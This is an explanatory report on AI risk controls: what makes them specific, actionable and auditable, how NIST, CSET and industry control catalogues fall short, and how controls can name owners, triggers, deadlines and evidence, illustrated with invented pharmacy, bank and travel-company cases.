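# Specificity and auditability of AI risk controls: what makes a recommendation actionable

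## What is a risk control, and when is it specific, actionable or auditable?

A risk control is a measure that an organisation takes to make some harm less likely or less severe. For example, a company that offers an AI chatbot to the public might train the model to refuse certain requests, run a second program that screens its answers, and keep staff on call who can switch the service off. Governments, standards bodies and research groups have published long lists of such measures for AI, and the items vary greatly in detail. Some specify a task, a deadline and a responsible person. Others amount to "ensure human oversight" or "conduct appropriate testing", so an engineer has to decide most of what to do, and a later inspector has to decide most of what to check.

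### Risk, control, audit, evidence

Most AI work uses "risk" to mean a combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. *Risk management* (2018), a set of guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for organisations of any kind, defines risk more broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good surprises as well as bad ones. It defines a control as any measure that "maintains and/or modifies risk", such as a policy, a device or a way of working.

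This report uses "control" more narrowly, to mean a technical or organisational measure intended to reduce the likelihood or severity of a harm. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, call much the same thing a mitigation. ISO notes that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". A measure that fails is therefore still a control, and a company does not reduce risk merely by having one.

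An audit is a check by somebody independent of the work. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) defines it as a systematic, documented process in which the auditor gathers evidence and compares it with a set of requirements, called criteria, to determine how far the organisation meets them. The criteria can come from a law, a contract, a published standard or the organisation's own policies. The auditor may be an employee from another department (a first-party audit), a customer checking a supplier (second-party), or an outside body such as a certifier or regulator (third-party).

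GAO's *Requirements*, part of the auditing standards of the US Government Accountability Office, defines the criterion as the required or desired state and the condition as the situation the auditor finds. The auditor compares the two. Suppose an online pharmacy requires its chatbot to pass every question about doses to a human pharmacist. That rule is the criterion. An auditor pulls 300 dose questions from the chat logs and finds that the chatbot answered 12 of them itself. That result is the condition. In GAO's scheme, a full finding would also include the cause (perhaps the software does not recognise misspelt drug names) and the effect (perhaps a customer took too much of a drug).

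Audit evidence is the information auditors use to reach a verdict. GAO sorts it into physical evidence, which auditors observe or inspect directly, documentary evidence such as logs and contracts, and testimonial evidence from interviews and questionnaires. Auditors need enough evidence to persuade a knowledgeable person, and it must be relevant, valid and reliable. A large quantity does not make up for failing any of those three requirements. For example, ten million chat logs from the months before the pharmacy adopted its rule are not evidence of whether the chatbot follows it.

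### From principle to test

Almost everyone agrees that AI should be safe, and almost nobody could say on that basis what to do tomorrow. Between the principle and a day's work lie several levels of wording. The pharmacy, which is an invented case, might fill them in like this:

| Level | Wording |
| --- | --- |
| Principle | AI should be safe. |
| Objective | No customer takes a wrong dose because of something the chatbot wrote. |
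| Control | The chatbot passes every question about doses to a pharmacist and does not answer it. |
| Procedure | A filter flags messages about doses, and the duty pharmacist replies within 15 minutes. Each Monday the product manager reads 50 unflagged chats and sends any missed question to the engineer, who corrects the filter by Friday. |
| Test | Each month a tester from outside the product team sends the chatbot 200 dose questions, 40 of them misspelt. The pharmacy passes if at least 198 reach a pharmacist. |

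Each step down the table involves a decision that can't be deduced from the level above. The pharmacy chose to bring in a pharmacist, but it could have pursued the same objective by having the chatbot quote the printed leaflet or by taking the chatbot off the website. Two pharmacies can have the same top two lines of the table and run quite different services, which is part of why agreement on principles is easy to reach.

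The last step also involves a decision about quality that the control doesn't state. The control covers every dose question, but the test allows two misses in 200, so somebody decided that a one per cent miss rate was tolerable.

The upper levels stay useful once the lower ones exist. Real customers will ask questions that no tester thought of ("can I double up if I forgot last night's?"), so the pharmacy could pass its test every month while people come to harm. Staff can spot this only if they know the objective.

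Real commitments can be less specific than a control. In September 2026, six AI companies signed voluntary commitments with the White House. According to Duball (2026), in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, these include "robust internal controls" to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of a model. Alignment is roughly how far a model's behaviour matches what people intend. This commitment is somewhere between an objective and a control. It includes an activity, monitoring, and something to monitor, but no frequency and no result that would count as a problem.

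*Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, offers one method for making recommendations more specific. It splits each recommendation into pairs of an action and a subject, so "Articulate the organization's mission and develop a strategy to achieve its objectives" becomes "articulate mission" and "develop strategy". Splitting alone does little, since "develop strategy" is as open as the original sentence. Crichton and colleagues make the resulting steps more useful by adding when in the adoption of an AI system each one falls, at what level of the organisation, which teams are likely to be involved, and where to read about how to do it. They name teams rather than individual jobs because organisations differ so much.

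### Vague, ambiguous, general, incomplete

People who complain that a control is "too vague" may have any of four complaints in mind, and the repairs differ.

In the strict sense, wording is vague when it has no settled boundary between meeting it and failing it. A company told to "respond promptly to reports of misuse" clearly complies if it responds within an hour and clearly fails if it takes three months. If it takes four days, it can know every fact about what it did and still not know whether it complied. Saeri and colleagues give a broader example, "implement appropriate risk controls", as the kind of obligation that regulators need to translate into something more measurable.

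Words like "appropriate" work well in some trades because custom establishes what they mean. ISO's auditing guidelines allow for this, since a requirement can be an unwritten expectation implied by common practice. AI seems to have fewer established customs. Saeri and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI experts in which 26% answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, apparently because many of them did not know what it was.

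Ambiguous wording has two or more meanings, each of which may be precise. "Test the model before release" could mean before the company's own staff start using it or before the public does, and those dates can be months apart. An auditor could check either reading, but the control fails if the company picks one and the auditor the other. "Red teaming", which broadly means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses, is also ambiguous. Saeri and colleagues found the term in wide use for different activities, by different people, that reduce risk in different ways. To fix an ambiguous control, someone has to choose one meaning and write it down; adding a number does not help.

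A general control often does not need to be made more specific, because it can cover many cases and still be precise. One such control might read, "Before any AI model goes to customers, an employee who did not help to build it signs the test results." It applies to a chatbot, an image generator and a fraud detector alike, and anyone with access to the records can tell whether it happened for each of them. A narrow control can still be vague. "The night moderator in the Leeds office should keep a reasonable eye on the image generator" concerns one person and one system, but nobody could say what would breach it. The main danger with general wording is that it may not fit particular cases well. Crichton and colleagues wrote their guide for every sector and type of use, and they warn that it will miss things that matter in particular ones.

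A control can also be incomplete. "Re-run the safety tests within seven days" has a firm deadline and, if the company has only one set of safety tests, a single meaning. But it omits the event that starts the seven days, and defining the terms more carefully will not supply it. Saeri and colleagues report a similar omission in many of the measures they collected, which do not specify the risk they address and are therefore harder to select, carry out and evaluate.

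A short sentence can have several of these faults. "Conduct regular red teaming" is vague about frequency, ambiguous about the activity, and incomplete because no one is assigned to do it. Changing "regular" to "quarterly" fixes only the vagueness, but makes the sentence look much more rigorous than it is.

### Doing it and checking it

A control is specific when it states who does what, to what, when and how well, precisely enough that two competent readers would do much the same thing. It is actionable when it has enough detail, resources and know-how behind it for a named organisation to begin the work. It is auditable when its wording and records let an independent person reach a justified verdict on whether the organisation meets it.

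ISO's standard for such verdicts is that auditors who work separately should reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances. Its guidelines link this consistency to auditors' principles, such as integrity and reliance on evidence. But even two scrupulous auditors with identical logs may disagree about what counts as "appropriate".

A control can be actionable or auditable without being both. For example, a product team told to think carefully about misuse before launch can start immediately, and doing so may help a lot. But an auditor who comes later may find only a calendar entry, some minutes, and team members who remember thinking carefully. The calendar entry shows that the team planned to meet, but none of this evidence establishes whether anyone was careful. GAO treats testimony from people with a stake in the answer as weaker than testimony from unbiased people.

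Suppose a regulator orders a five-person start-up to run its model on a classified set of weapons questions and file the score by 1 March. The regulator can check compliance in a minute by looking for the score on file. But the start-up cannot run the test because it has no security clearance.

In a third kind of case, a control is easy to follow and easy to check but may change nothing. These cases cause more trouble in practice, probably because the controls look tidy. For example, if a rule requires the chief executive to sign the AI safety policy every year, the audit result is the same whether or not the executive reads it. ISO's vocabulary distinguishes conformity, which is the fulfilment of a requirement, from effectiveness, which is how far an organisation carries out its plans and gets the results it planned for. Auditors of controls make a related distinction between design effectiveness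 (whether the control would achieve its aim if people followed it as written) and operating effectiveness (whether people followed it throughout the period).

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the six companies accepted in December under the White House commitments. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. The hiring commitment is very easy to check because it specifies an action and a date. But the auditors may be hired a month before the standards they would most naturally audit against are in place, and Stan points out that the commitments set no date for finishing the audits. The auditors could start with a company's existing policies, which ISO's guidelines accept as audit criteria, but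 a clean result would then show only that the company met those policies, even if they were undemanding.

### The misuse-monitoring example

An example of a risk control is *monitor the deployed model for misuse and respond*. A deployed model is one that people are already using, and misuse means using it to cause harm, such as writing fraudulent emails or breaking into computers. The wording of this control is invented, but nine of the 13 frameworks that Saeri and colleagues examined include some form of monitoring after deployment.

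Few people would object to this control, but it has most of the faults above. "Misuse" is vague. It clearly covers a request for help with a break-in, but it may or may not cover a string of odd questions about door locks. "Monitor" is ambiguous, since it could mean that software scans every conversation or that a person reads a few each week. "Respond" is incomplete, because nobody is assigned to respond and there is no time limit. The control is also general, since it would apply to almost any AI product, but generality alone is harmless. A company carrying out the control, or an auditor checking it, would have to settle at least the following.

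- People: who watches, who has the authority to suspend a customer's account, and who covers nights and weekends?
- Processes: what happens between the first alert and the decision, and where do staff record it?
- Technology: which tools detect misuse, and which conversations can they not see?
- Success metrics: what number would show that the monitoring catches misuse, when the misuse it misses leaves no alert to count?
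- Context: should a homework helper and a tool for security researchers have the same monitoring, given that a request to break into a server may be an attack on one and an ordinary day's work on the other?
- Quality level: how much missed misuse, how many wrongly suspended customers and how slow a response would still be good enough, and who decides?

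## How specific is the guidance that organisations are given today?

A company that looked to the published guidance to answer the open questions about misuse monitoring would find thousands of recommendations, but would still have to answer most of the questions itself. Researchers have collected, merged and criticised much of this guidance, but few set out to measure how specific it is, so their numbers need some interpretation. It helps to look at some of the wording first.

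### What NIST asks for

*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. It divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). Under each function, it lists short statements of what should be true once an organisation has done the work.

One item in the NIST AI Risk Management Framework reads, in full, "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." A risk tolerance is the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear in pursuit of its objectives. An auditor could check in minutes whether the document exists, but any tolerance would satisfy the item, including a reckless one.

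Another NIST statement begins "Processes for human oversight are defined, assessed, and documented", and adds that this should follow the organisation's own policies. The reader still has to decide what the overseer looks at, whether the overseer can stop the system, and which assessment findings would make the process inadequate. NIST writes most of these statements in the passive voice, without naming who does the defining and assessing. One exception makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about risk.

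NIST's guidance on monitoring comes closer to an instruction. The organisation should plan ongoing monitoring and periodic review of its risk management and define roles clearly, "including determining the frequency of periodic review". A company applying this to the control "monitor the deployed model for misuse and respond" would at least have to name some people and choose a review interval. NIST doesn't suggest an interval, though, so a company that reviews its monitoring weekly and one that does so every two years could both say they follow the framework.

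NIST left these gaps on purpose. The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance" because NIST wanted it to suit organisations of every size and sector, and regards acceptable risk as "highly contextual" and likely to change over time. NIST says organisations should follow the existing rules of their sector and, where there are none, "define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves. It also notes that experts have not agreed on robust ways to measure AI risk, and that people can game or oversimplify the existing measures. This looks like another reason not to set one numerical limit for every organisation, though NIST does not draw that connection.

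The argument seems right, since a playlist recommender and a program that reads chest scans should not have the same permitted error rate. But it justifies only leaving the number blank. Each organisation could still be asked to choose a number and defend it, and the statement on risk tolerances covers only writing one down. NIST concedes that, as long as people struggle to specify tolerances, a risk management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" in some contexts.

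NIST's companion documents give more detail. The Playbook, an online resource, offers "suggested tactical actions", and organisations can use whichever suit them. Both the Playbook and the framework are voluntary, and NIST warns that the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist". A profile adapts the framework to a particular setting or technology, and in 2024 NIST published one for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Saeri and colleagues describe one of its measures as updating due diligence processes for purchases of generative AI systems, which indicates that the measure is meant for purchasing departments.

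*Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) classes NIST's framework as process-based, although NIST describes the framework's statements as outcomes. A process-based standard requires an organisation to follow certain procedures, while an outcome-based standard sets a level of performance the system must reach. The two descriptions are compatible because many of NIST's outcomes consist of having a process in place.

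According to Schiff, auditors can verify a procedure fairly easily, but staff may follow it only superficially. A performance target leaves engineers free to find their own solution, but it may be hard to audit and easy to game. Even standards with some performance content, such as the ISO reports on robustness and bias, often don't set precise numerical thresholds. Schiff draws on an analysis of more than 500 AI standards and counts vague operational guidance among the field's main problems.

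It is hard to say whether the framework's openness has helped or hurt in practice. In 2023, NIST left evaluating the framework's effectiveness to future work. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page, the agency is now revising the framework.

### A great deal of advice, loosely labelled

Many organisations besides NIST publish guidance on AI. *Harmonizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) condenses more than 7,000 recommended practices from 52 documents into 258. It sorts these into 34 topics under five headings: governance, safety, security, privacy, and detection and response. CSET, the research centre that published the work, says an organisation would need more than 900 recommendations from at least seven existing frameworks to get the same coverage.

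According to CSET, organisations struggle to use the existing guidance because there is too much of it, it comes from scattered sources, and many organisations cannot follow the language. Many also lack the money or in-house experts to work out what applies to them, and small organisations struggle the most.

A shorter list solves the reading problem but may do little for specificity, because a sentence that summarises about 27 others is likely to keep what they share and lose the details on which they differ. The instruction to "develop strategy", quoted earlier, comes from this kind of condensed recommendation. CSET's researchers apparently also thought the list needed more detail, since they followed it with the implementation guide described earlier.

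A single list for every organisation also has to cover a lot that is not specific to AI. CSET gives each recommendation an "AI score", which shows how much of its content comes from AI guidance and how much from older fields such as cybersecurity. A company that already has a decent security department can use the score to see roughly which advice is new to it.

Saeri and colleagues worked on a smaller scale and kept the items separate. They chose 13 widely discussed documents from 2023 to 2025, including NIST's generative AI profile, a draft EU code of practice and a Californian bill, and copied out 831 measures by hand. They had hoped to use language models for much of the copying, but the models missed some measures, merged others and invented a few.

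The choice of documents affects the totals. NIST's profile supplied 203 measures and a UK government paper on frontier AI supplied 170, together 45% of the collection. The counts therefore depend heavily on how finely these two publishers divided their advice. Saeri and colleagues did not search systematically, and they left out sector-specific guidance, which might give more detailed instructions.

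Saeri and colleagues sorted the measures into 23 groups. "Testing and auditing" contains 127 measures and "risk management" 125, together 30% of the total. These groups are large partly because the publishers care about both topics, since all 13 documents discuss risk management and 12 discuss testing. But the groups are also very broad. They defined risk management as systematic methods that "identify, evaluate, and manage AI risks", which describes most of a safety department's work.

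As a result, the risk management group contains dissimilar measures: checks on whether a laboratory's safety framework is adequate, a formal technique for analysing hazards, and the purchasing measure from NIST's profile. Testing and auditing covers red teaming, audits, benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and bug bounties (payments to people who report faults). In the July 2025 version of their work, Saeri and colleagues admit that they made the scheme less coherent by choosing groups broad enough to hold as many measures as possible.

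They also warned that an organisation might take "nearly any action" that identifies, evaluates or mitigates AI risks and believe, or claim, that it is doing risk management. So a company that says it practises AI risk management has told its customers very little. It may have a spreadsheet of risks that someone opens once a year, or it may have spent a year on a hazard analysis. The term is loose, but the individual measures can still be precise. Hazard analysis, for example, is an established, named method.

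Sixteen measures fitted no group. A few of these are clear enough but concern communication, such as "testimonies to policymakers". Others, such as "safety culture", describe a condition of the whole organisation, and Saeri and colleagues note that such conditions do not easily translate into separate actions. But they suggest that culture and team structure may help explain why some organisations carry out the same measures well and others badly. If so, a list of only discrete, checkable tasks would omit something important.

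Four of the 13 documents, with 71 measures between them, do not connect their measures to any risk. Two more, with 221 measures, make the connection only implicitly, for instance by mentioning a danger in a measure's description. The remaining seven, with 539 measures, make it explicitly. These figures describe whole documents, so they don't show how many individual measures are not connected to a risk.

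The missing link matters because, as Saeri and colleagues point out, someone worried about misinformation would probably need different measures from someone worried about a model with dangerous capabilities. The misuse-monitoring example does fairly well here, because "misuse" at least roughly identifies the kind of harm.

The scan is better evidence of muddled vocabulary than of missing detail, because the researchers recorded each measure's name and description but not whether it came with a responsible person, a deadline or a standard of success.

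### An audit of three documents

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) looks for missing detail in AI guidance to assess how well it would protect an organisation that relied on it for security. It covers three documents: NIST's framework, a risk toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator (the Information Commissioner's Office, or ICO), and ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI. It adapts its method from an earlier audit of US security standards.

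Five researchers with between 8 and 27 years of experience read the documents line by line. They logged a concern wherever an organisation that followed the text as written might weaken its security or expose sensitive data, and they assigned each concern a cause. Madhavan and colleagues report 136 concerns:

| Cause | NIST | ICO toolkit | ALTAI | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under-defined process (missing instructions or details) | 32 | 9 | 19 | 60 |
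| Ambiguous specification (unclear description) | 20 | 8 | 5 | 33 |
| Data vulnerability (could lead to a data breach) | 16 | 11 | 4 | 31 |
| Unenforceable control (nobody could enforce it as written) | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| Total | 78 | 30 | 28 | 136 |

About two thirds of the concerns are about missing instructions or unclear descriptions. The auditors objected that NIST's material refers to "acceptable limits" without defining acceptable, and to "regular tracking" without giving a frequency or method. The ICO toolkit recommends "appropriate" technical measures against bias. ALTAI calls for "state-of-the-art" data protection without explaining what that would be. Organisations use these documents, which have the same faults as the misuse-monitoring control.

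The auditors agreed well on whether a concern was present, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.84 and 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Those scores don't cover the auditors' separate judgments of how likely and how serious each concern was. The paper's four headline metrics depend on those judgments or on how the auditors sorted the concerns.

The auditors rated every concern's probability from 1 (unlikely) to 5 (frequent) and its severity from 1 (negligible) to 4 (catastrophic), then multiplied the two to get its risk score. If they judged trouble from "regular tracking" to be likely (4) and critical (3), for example, the score would be 12. Rating it one step lower on each scale would reduce the score to 6.

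The Risk Severity Index is the average of these scores, so it can range from 1 to 20. NIST's framework gets 10.54, the ICO toolkit 10.10 and ALTAI 9.21. These gaps are small enough that marking one document slightly more harshly could change the order.

The Root Cause Vulnerability Score is the share of a document's total risk score that comes from one cause. For each document, the paper reports the average of these shares. The shares add up to 1, so their average is always 1 divided by the number of causes. That gives 0.25 for the two documents with four causes and 0.33 for ALTAI, which has three, matching the published figures. ALTAI scores higher only because it had no concerns in the "unenforceable" row, but Madhavan and colleagues treat its higher score as a sign of weak process definitions.

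The Attack Vector Potential Index is supposed to measure how exposed a system is to attack. Madhavan and colleagues multiply each cause's share of the concerns by its share of the total risk score, then add up the results. ALTAI's 28 concerns split by cause into groups of 19, 5 and 4 (68%, 18% and 14%). If concerns are about equally serious whatever their cause, the two shares are about the same, and the index is roughly 0.68² + 0.18² + 0.14², or 0.51. That matches the published value, and the same calculation reproduces the published values for NIST (0.29) and the ICO toolkit (0.30).

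The index measures how concentrated the concerns are in a single cause, which has little to do with exposure to attack. Adding 15 equally serious ambiguous terms to ALTAI would make the document worse but lower its index to 0.42.

The Compliance-Security Gap Percentage is the share of concerns rated high or extremely high. Madhavan and colleagues call these concerns "unaddressed", but the formula uses only the rating. The published values are 69% for NIST, 75% for ALTAI and 80% for the ICO toolkit. However, the counts of ratings in the paper's text give 63%, 61% and 63%, which are nearly equal. The statement that NIST's framework "leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed" therefore means, at most, that the auditors rated about two thirds of the concerns they raised as serious.

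Given these problems, it would be unwise to choose between frameworks based on the rankings. The list of concerns is unaffected, and a reader can check it against the documents phrase by phrase.

Four outside experts also reviewed some of the concerns, mostly those rated high. They rejected nine about NIST's framework, judging that competent AI and security staff could deal with them safely. Whether a phrase is specific enough can therefore depend on the expertise of the organisation using it.

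The experts also changed the auditors' minds about a line in the ICO toolkit that recommends consulting a data protection officer. The auditors had called it too ambiguous to act on. The experts replied that an organisation could make it enforceable by documenting the consultation, so the line did not need rewording.

Madhavan and colleagues assess these documents as security standards, though they acknowledge that the ICO wrote its toolkit to protect people's rights and that ALTAI's purpose is to promote trustworthy AI. They don't claim that either document fails at its own purpose, but they object that organisations rely on such documents for security. If so, the gaps matter to those organisations, though the study didn't measure how many organisations do this. It also assessed each document in isolation, whereas a company may well have ordinary security rules that fill some of the gaps.

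The paper pairs its findings with well-known failures, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016 and a leak of private data at the internet company Cloudflare in 2017. Both happened years before NIST published its framework, so they illustrate what can go wrong but are not evidence that following any of this wording harmed an organisation.

### Government documents, and a more modest approach

Government documents often lack detailed instructions too. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) compares what US federal documents on AI cover with experts' views of which sectors are most vulnerable. Fewer than half of the documents that mention any category of risk give detailed measures for governing it. Some instruct officials to draw up a roadmap for handling security vulnerabilities but provide no criteria for assessing them. Others call for coordination between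 departments without making anyone responsible for it.

The study suggests that this may be symbolic governance, in which officials acknowledge a risk but never turn it into enforceable terms. It also cautions that length and specificity alone cannot establish this. That seems fair, since a short document may rely on detailed rules that already exist elsewhere.

Guidance has become more organised. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes new reporting and regulatory frameworks since the start of 2025, and several AI developers have written their own safety frameworks. The same report finds that evidence on whether risk management practices work in the real world "remains limited". Organisations may therefore be getting better-organised guidance on measures that have had little testing.

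The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) supplements broader frameworks such as NIST's with guidance on AI models that can do many different tasks. It concentrates on "small, simple pieces of guidance", especially about factors that could lead to very serious harm, and includes them only where it seems possible to write suitable guidance now. Topics that need more time go on a published roadmap for later versions, so a company using the profile can see which problems it will have to work out for itself in the meantime.

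## Which people, processes and technology does a control require?

When published guidance leaves a question open, someone inside the company has to settle it before the work can start. Most of these questions concern people, processes or technology. For example, a hypothetical bank uses a model to help decide who gets a loan and has adopted the control "test the model for unfair refusals before each release".

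### What the bank has to settle

The control needs an owner, who is accountable for making sure the testing happens, and someone to run the tests. At the bank, these might be the head of lending and a data scientist. Somebody also needs the power to delay a release when the results are bad. If only the sales director has that power, and she has promised customers a launch date, a bad result may not delay the release.

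The data scientist needs to know some statistics and some discrimination law. She also needs enough time to run the tests. If each test takes two days and the bank releases a new version every week, testing takes up 40% of her working time. And she needs some independence, because if she built the model and tests it alone, she is evaluating her own work.

The process begins with a trigger. If the trigger is "each release", the bank has to decide whether a small change to the model's settings counts as a release. It then has to set the steps, their order and their deadlines, since a test that finishes after the launch can't stop a faulty model from launching. For escalation, it has to name a person who decides when the data scientist and the product manager disagree about a result. Finally, someone has to record the test in enough detail for a colleague to repeat it.

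The technology includes the testing software, the data, access to the model, and logs. Data may be the hardest part, because comparing refusal rates between ethnic groups requires knowing applicants' ethnicity, which the bank may never have collected. The tester also needs access to the version of the model that customers will get, because results from an older version may not apply to it. The logs should show which version she tested and when.

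Spending more in one area doesn't always make up for a gap in another. If a bank had no data on ethnicity, hiring ten more data scientists would not help much.

### CSET's implementation guide

The guide by Crichton and colleagues, described earlier for the way it splits recommendations into actions and subjects, tries to supply this kind of detail for AI in general. It covers six questions:

- What should the organisation do? Crichton and colleagues ended up with 814 pairs, then merged similar ones into 232 steps. (The guide's conclusion gives 238.)
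- When? Each step belongs to one of five stages: review, planning, implementation, deployment and operation. These divide into 19 substages, from self-assessment to improvement, after which the cycle starts again.
- Where? Each step has one of seven levels, from the whole organisation down through operations, workforce, infrastructure and data to the model and the finished system.
- Who? Each step has one or more owners from a list of teams, such as finance, privacy, or trust and safety, which deals with harmful output and behaviour.
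- How? Each step comes with a few lines of advice and links to outside resources, 1,225 in all.
- Why? Codes beside each step lead back to the recommendations that it serves.

The "how" and "why" answers are less informative than they look. The links explain how to do a task, but Crichton and colleagues point out that they are not evidence in favour of doing it. The codes only trace a step to earlier guidance that recommended something similar, so a reader who follows them may not learn which harm the step prevents or whether it works.

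The recommendation to articulate a mission and develop a strategy, quoted earlier, has the code IT.1. In the guide, that code appears beside a step called "Objectives", in the planning stage, at the level of the whole organisation. The leadership team owns this step. The guide advises the team to write a mission statement, gather requirements from the business and its stakeholders, and set goals with an established method, such as the SMART criteria (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound). The team should then choose objectives for AI that fit those goals. The code also appears beside a step on choosing uses for AI, which the strategy and innovation teams own.

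This improves on "develop strategy" because a chief executive could put the items on a meeting agenda and look up the methods beforehand. But the guide sets no deadline for the step and no standard for judging whether the set of objectives is good enough. The SMART criteria would help with the standard, but they are only a suggestion.

Misuse monitoring has a separate entry, assigned to the trust and safety team as a whole. It recommends setting criteria for acceptable use or indicators of misuse and monitoring for them, considering software that detects unusual user behaviour, and looking for harmful uses outside the system's intended purpose.

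The response is harder to follow because it falls under several entries with different owners. The operations team draws up a scale for ranking incidents by severity. The communication team runs the on-call rota, and the workforce team assembles the people who respond. The operations and infrastructure teams contain the damage. Crichton and colleagues advise giving responders the power to make critical decisions, but don't specify whether these include suspending a customer, or which responder would make that decision.

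Crichton and colleagues criticise frameworks that ignore roles altogether, and naming teams seems a fair compromise in a guide for everyone. But an alert that passes through four or five teams can stall at any handover. Each organisation has to arrange the handovers itself, and it also has to set the deadlines, because the guide's advice on AI incidents is to respond "quickly".

### Two controls from two catalogues

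A control catalogue is a numbered list of controls from which an organisation picks the ones it needs. In *The Unified Control Framework*, Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025) present a catalogue of 42 controls from Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. They began with more than 100 controls, at least one for every risk on their list, and merged those that overlapped. Each control has a short description and longer guidance that lists actions, tools, common difficulties, the people best placed to act, and the evidence that would prove they acted.

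The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, which has 18 domains. Each control starts with a specification of a sentence or two. Separate documents explain how companies in different roles should implement it. For example, the Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) is for companies that build products on top of AI models. There are also separate guidelines for auditors.

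The table shows one control from each catalogue. CONTROL-001, from Credo AI, restricts access to AI systems. A&A-06, from the Matrix, covers fixing problems found in an audit.

| Question | CONTROL-001 (access) | A&A-06 (fixing audit findings) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner | None, though it lists four groups with a stake | The company must name a person or team for each finding |
| Power to stop a release | Not covered | Not covered |
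| Skills and hours | Not covered | Not covered |
| Trigger | None | An audit finding |
| Steps | Five, from writing a policy to setting up reviews | Plan, rank by risk, fix, retest, report |
| Deadline | None; reviews are "regular" | The company must set one |
| Escalation | Not covered | Required for high-risk findings and some delays |
| Record | Five kinds, including policies and access logs | Each finding, its fix and the test results |
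| Tools | Named products, such as Okta and Splunk | "Collaborative platforms" |

CONTROL-001 is clearer about technology than about people. An engineer can learn from it roughly what to buy, what to switch on and which files to keep. But although it lists "unclear ownership of access configurations" as a common difficulty, it names security administrators, IT administrators, compliance officers and development teams without making any of them the owner. CONTROL-001 is a simplified example, and the full guidance matches people to each action, which may help.

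To produce Credo AI's guidance, Eisenberg and colleagues had two language models, Claude and GPT-4o, fill in a template for each control, and then merged the drafts by hand. A panel of seven, mostly colleagues, reviewed the results, with one to three reviewers per control. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically survey people who do this work inside companies, and that they don't estimate how much risk any control removes. The steps are therefore plausible but untested suggestions. They write that a control needs a "configuration", a set of concrete tasks for a particular use, before a company can properly carry it out or have it audited.

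A&A-06 instead leaves most of the decisions to the company, which has to write them down. This makes sense, since the Cloud Security Alliance can't know who works at each company. An auditor could check that every finding has a name and a date beside it, but a date three years away would also pass. Some of the wording is no help, such as the advice that findings should receive "appropriate attention at all organizational levels".

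Dividing the guidance by role helps AI customers more than application providers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) gives a company that only buys AI services a much smaller job under A&A-06. The company tracks the critical findings in its supplier's audit reports and verifies that the fixes address the risks to its own uses. Most of the audit guidance for application providers repeats the shared text word for word, so a company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model gets much the same instructions as the company that trained the model.

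The auditing guidelines vary even more. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), one passage on secure development tells auditors to get a list of every model the company built or changed during the period and check it against the logs of training runs. This instruction is precise enough to follow, but it adds a requirement that the control's specification doesn't mention, because a company needs those logs to support its list in this way.

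The guidelines on input validation, which means screening what users send to a model, are much looser. Auditors are to confirm that there is "adequate coverage" of attacks, that red teaming happens "regularly", and that there are "periodic reassessments". The Cloud Security Alliance asks auditors to use professional judgement throughout, and these guidelines would require a lot of it.

### Naming the actor

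Researchers who study how hospitals adopt new practices have faced the same problem. In *Action, actor, context, target, time (AACTT)*, Presseau, McCleary and colleagues (2019) propose describing any behaviour in five parts. The action is something an observer could see, and the actor is the person or group who does it. The context is the setting. The target is whoever the actor does it to, for or with, and the time is when and for how long it happens.

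For example, a guideline to record a blood pressure reading for people with diabetes has an action and a target. Adding "in the clinic" and "at the annual review" supplies the context and the time, but a doctor, a nurse and an administrator could each still assume that one of the others will do it. Looking for the actor also shows that the guideline covers several actions. Somebody has to invite the patient, somebody has to take the reading, and somebody has to enter it in the record.

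An older version of the scheme did not include an actor, because it assumed that people were acting for themselves. Even that simpler version was rarely followed in full, which shows that vague instructions are not limited to AI. Presseau and colleagues cite a review of 67 reports on attempts to change behaviour, in which 69% specified the action clearly but only five covered all four parts.

The scheme can also describe chains of people, since one actor's target can be the next actor. A nurse can clean her hands only if maintenance staff have refilled the dispenser, and they can refill it only if a manager has bought the gel.

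CSET's guide contains a recommendation that shows what the scheme can do for AI. It tells organisations to ensure that a system "can be safely and promptly shut down when needed". This describes a state of affairs, and nobody in particular has to do anything. For a travel company with an AI booking assistant, the five parts might be:

- Action: switch off the assistant and confirm that it makes no more bookings.
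- Actor: the on-call engineer.
- Context: the live service, while the telephone support desk is open.
- Target: customers in the middle of a booking, whom the support desk takes over.
- Time: within ten minutes of an order from the duty manager, with a drill on the first Tuesday of each quarter.

Writing this out shows that the engineer depends on other people's work. The security team has to give the engineer the right permissions, the support desk needs a list of unfinished bookings, and the duty manager has to know that she can give the order. If any of these is missing, even a willing and competent engineer may fail.

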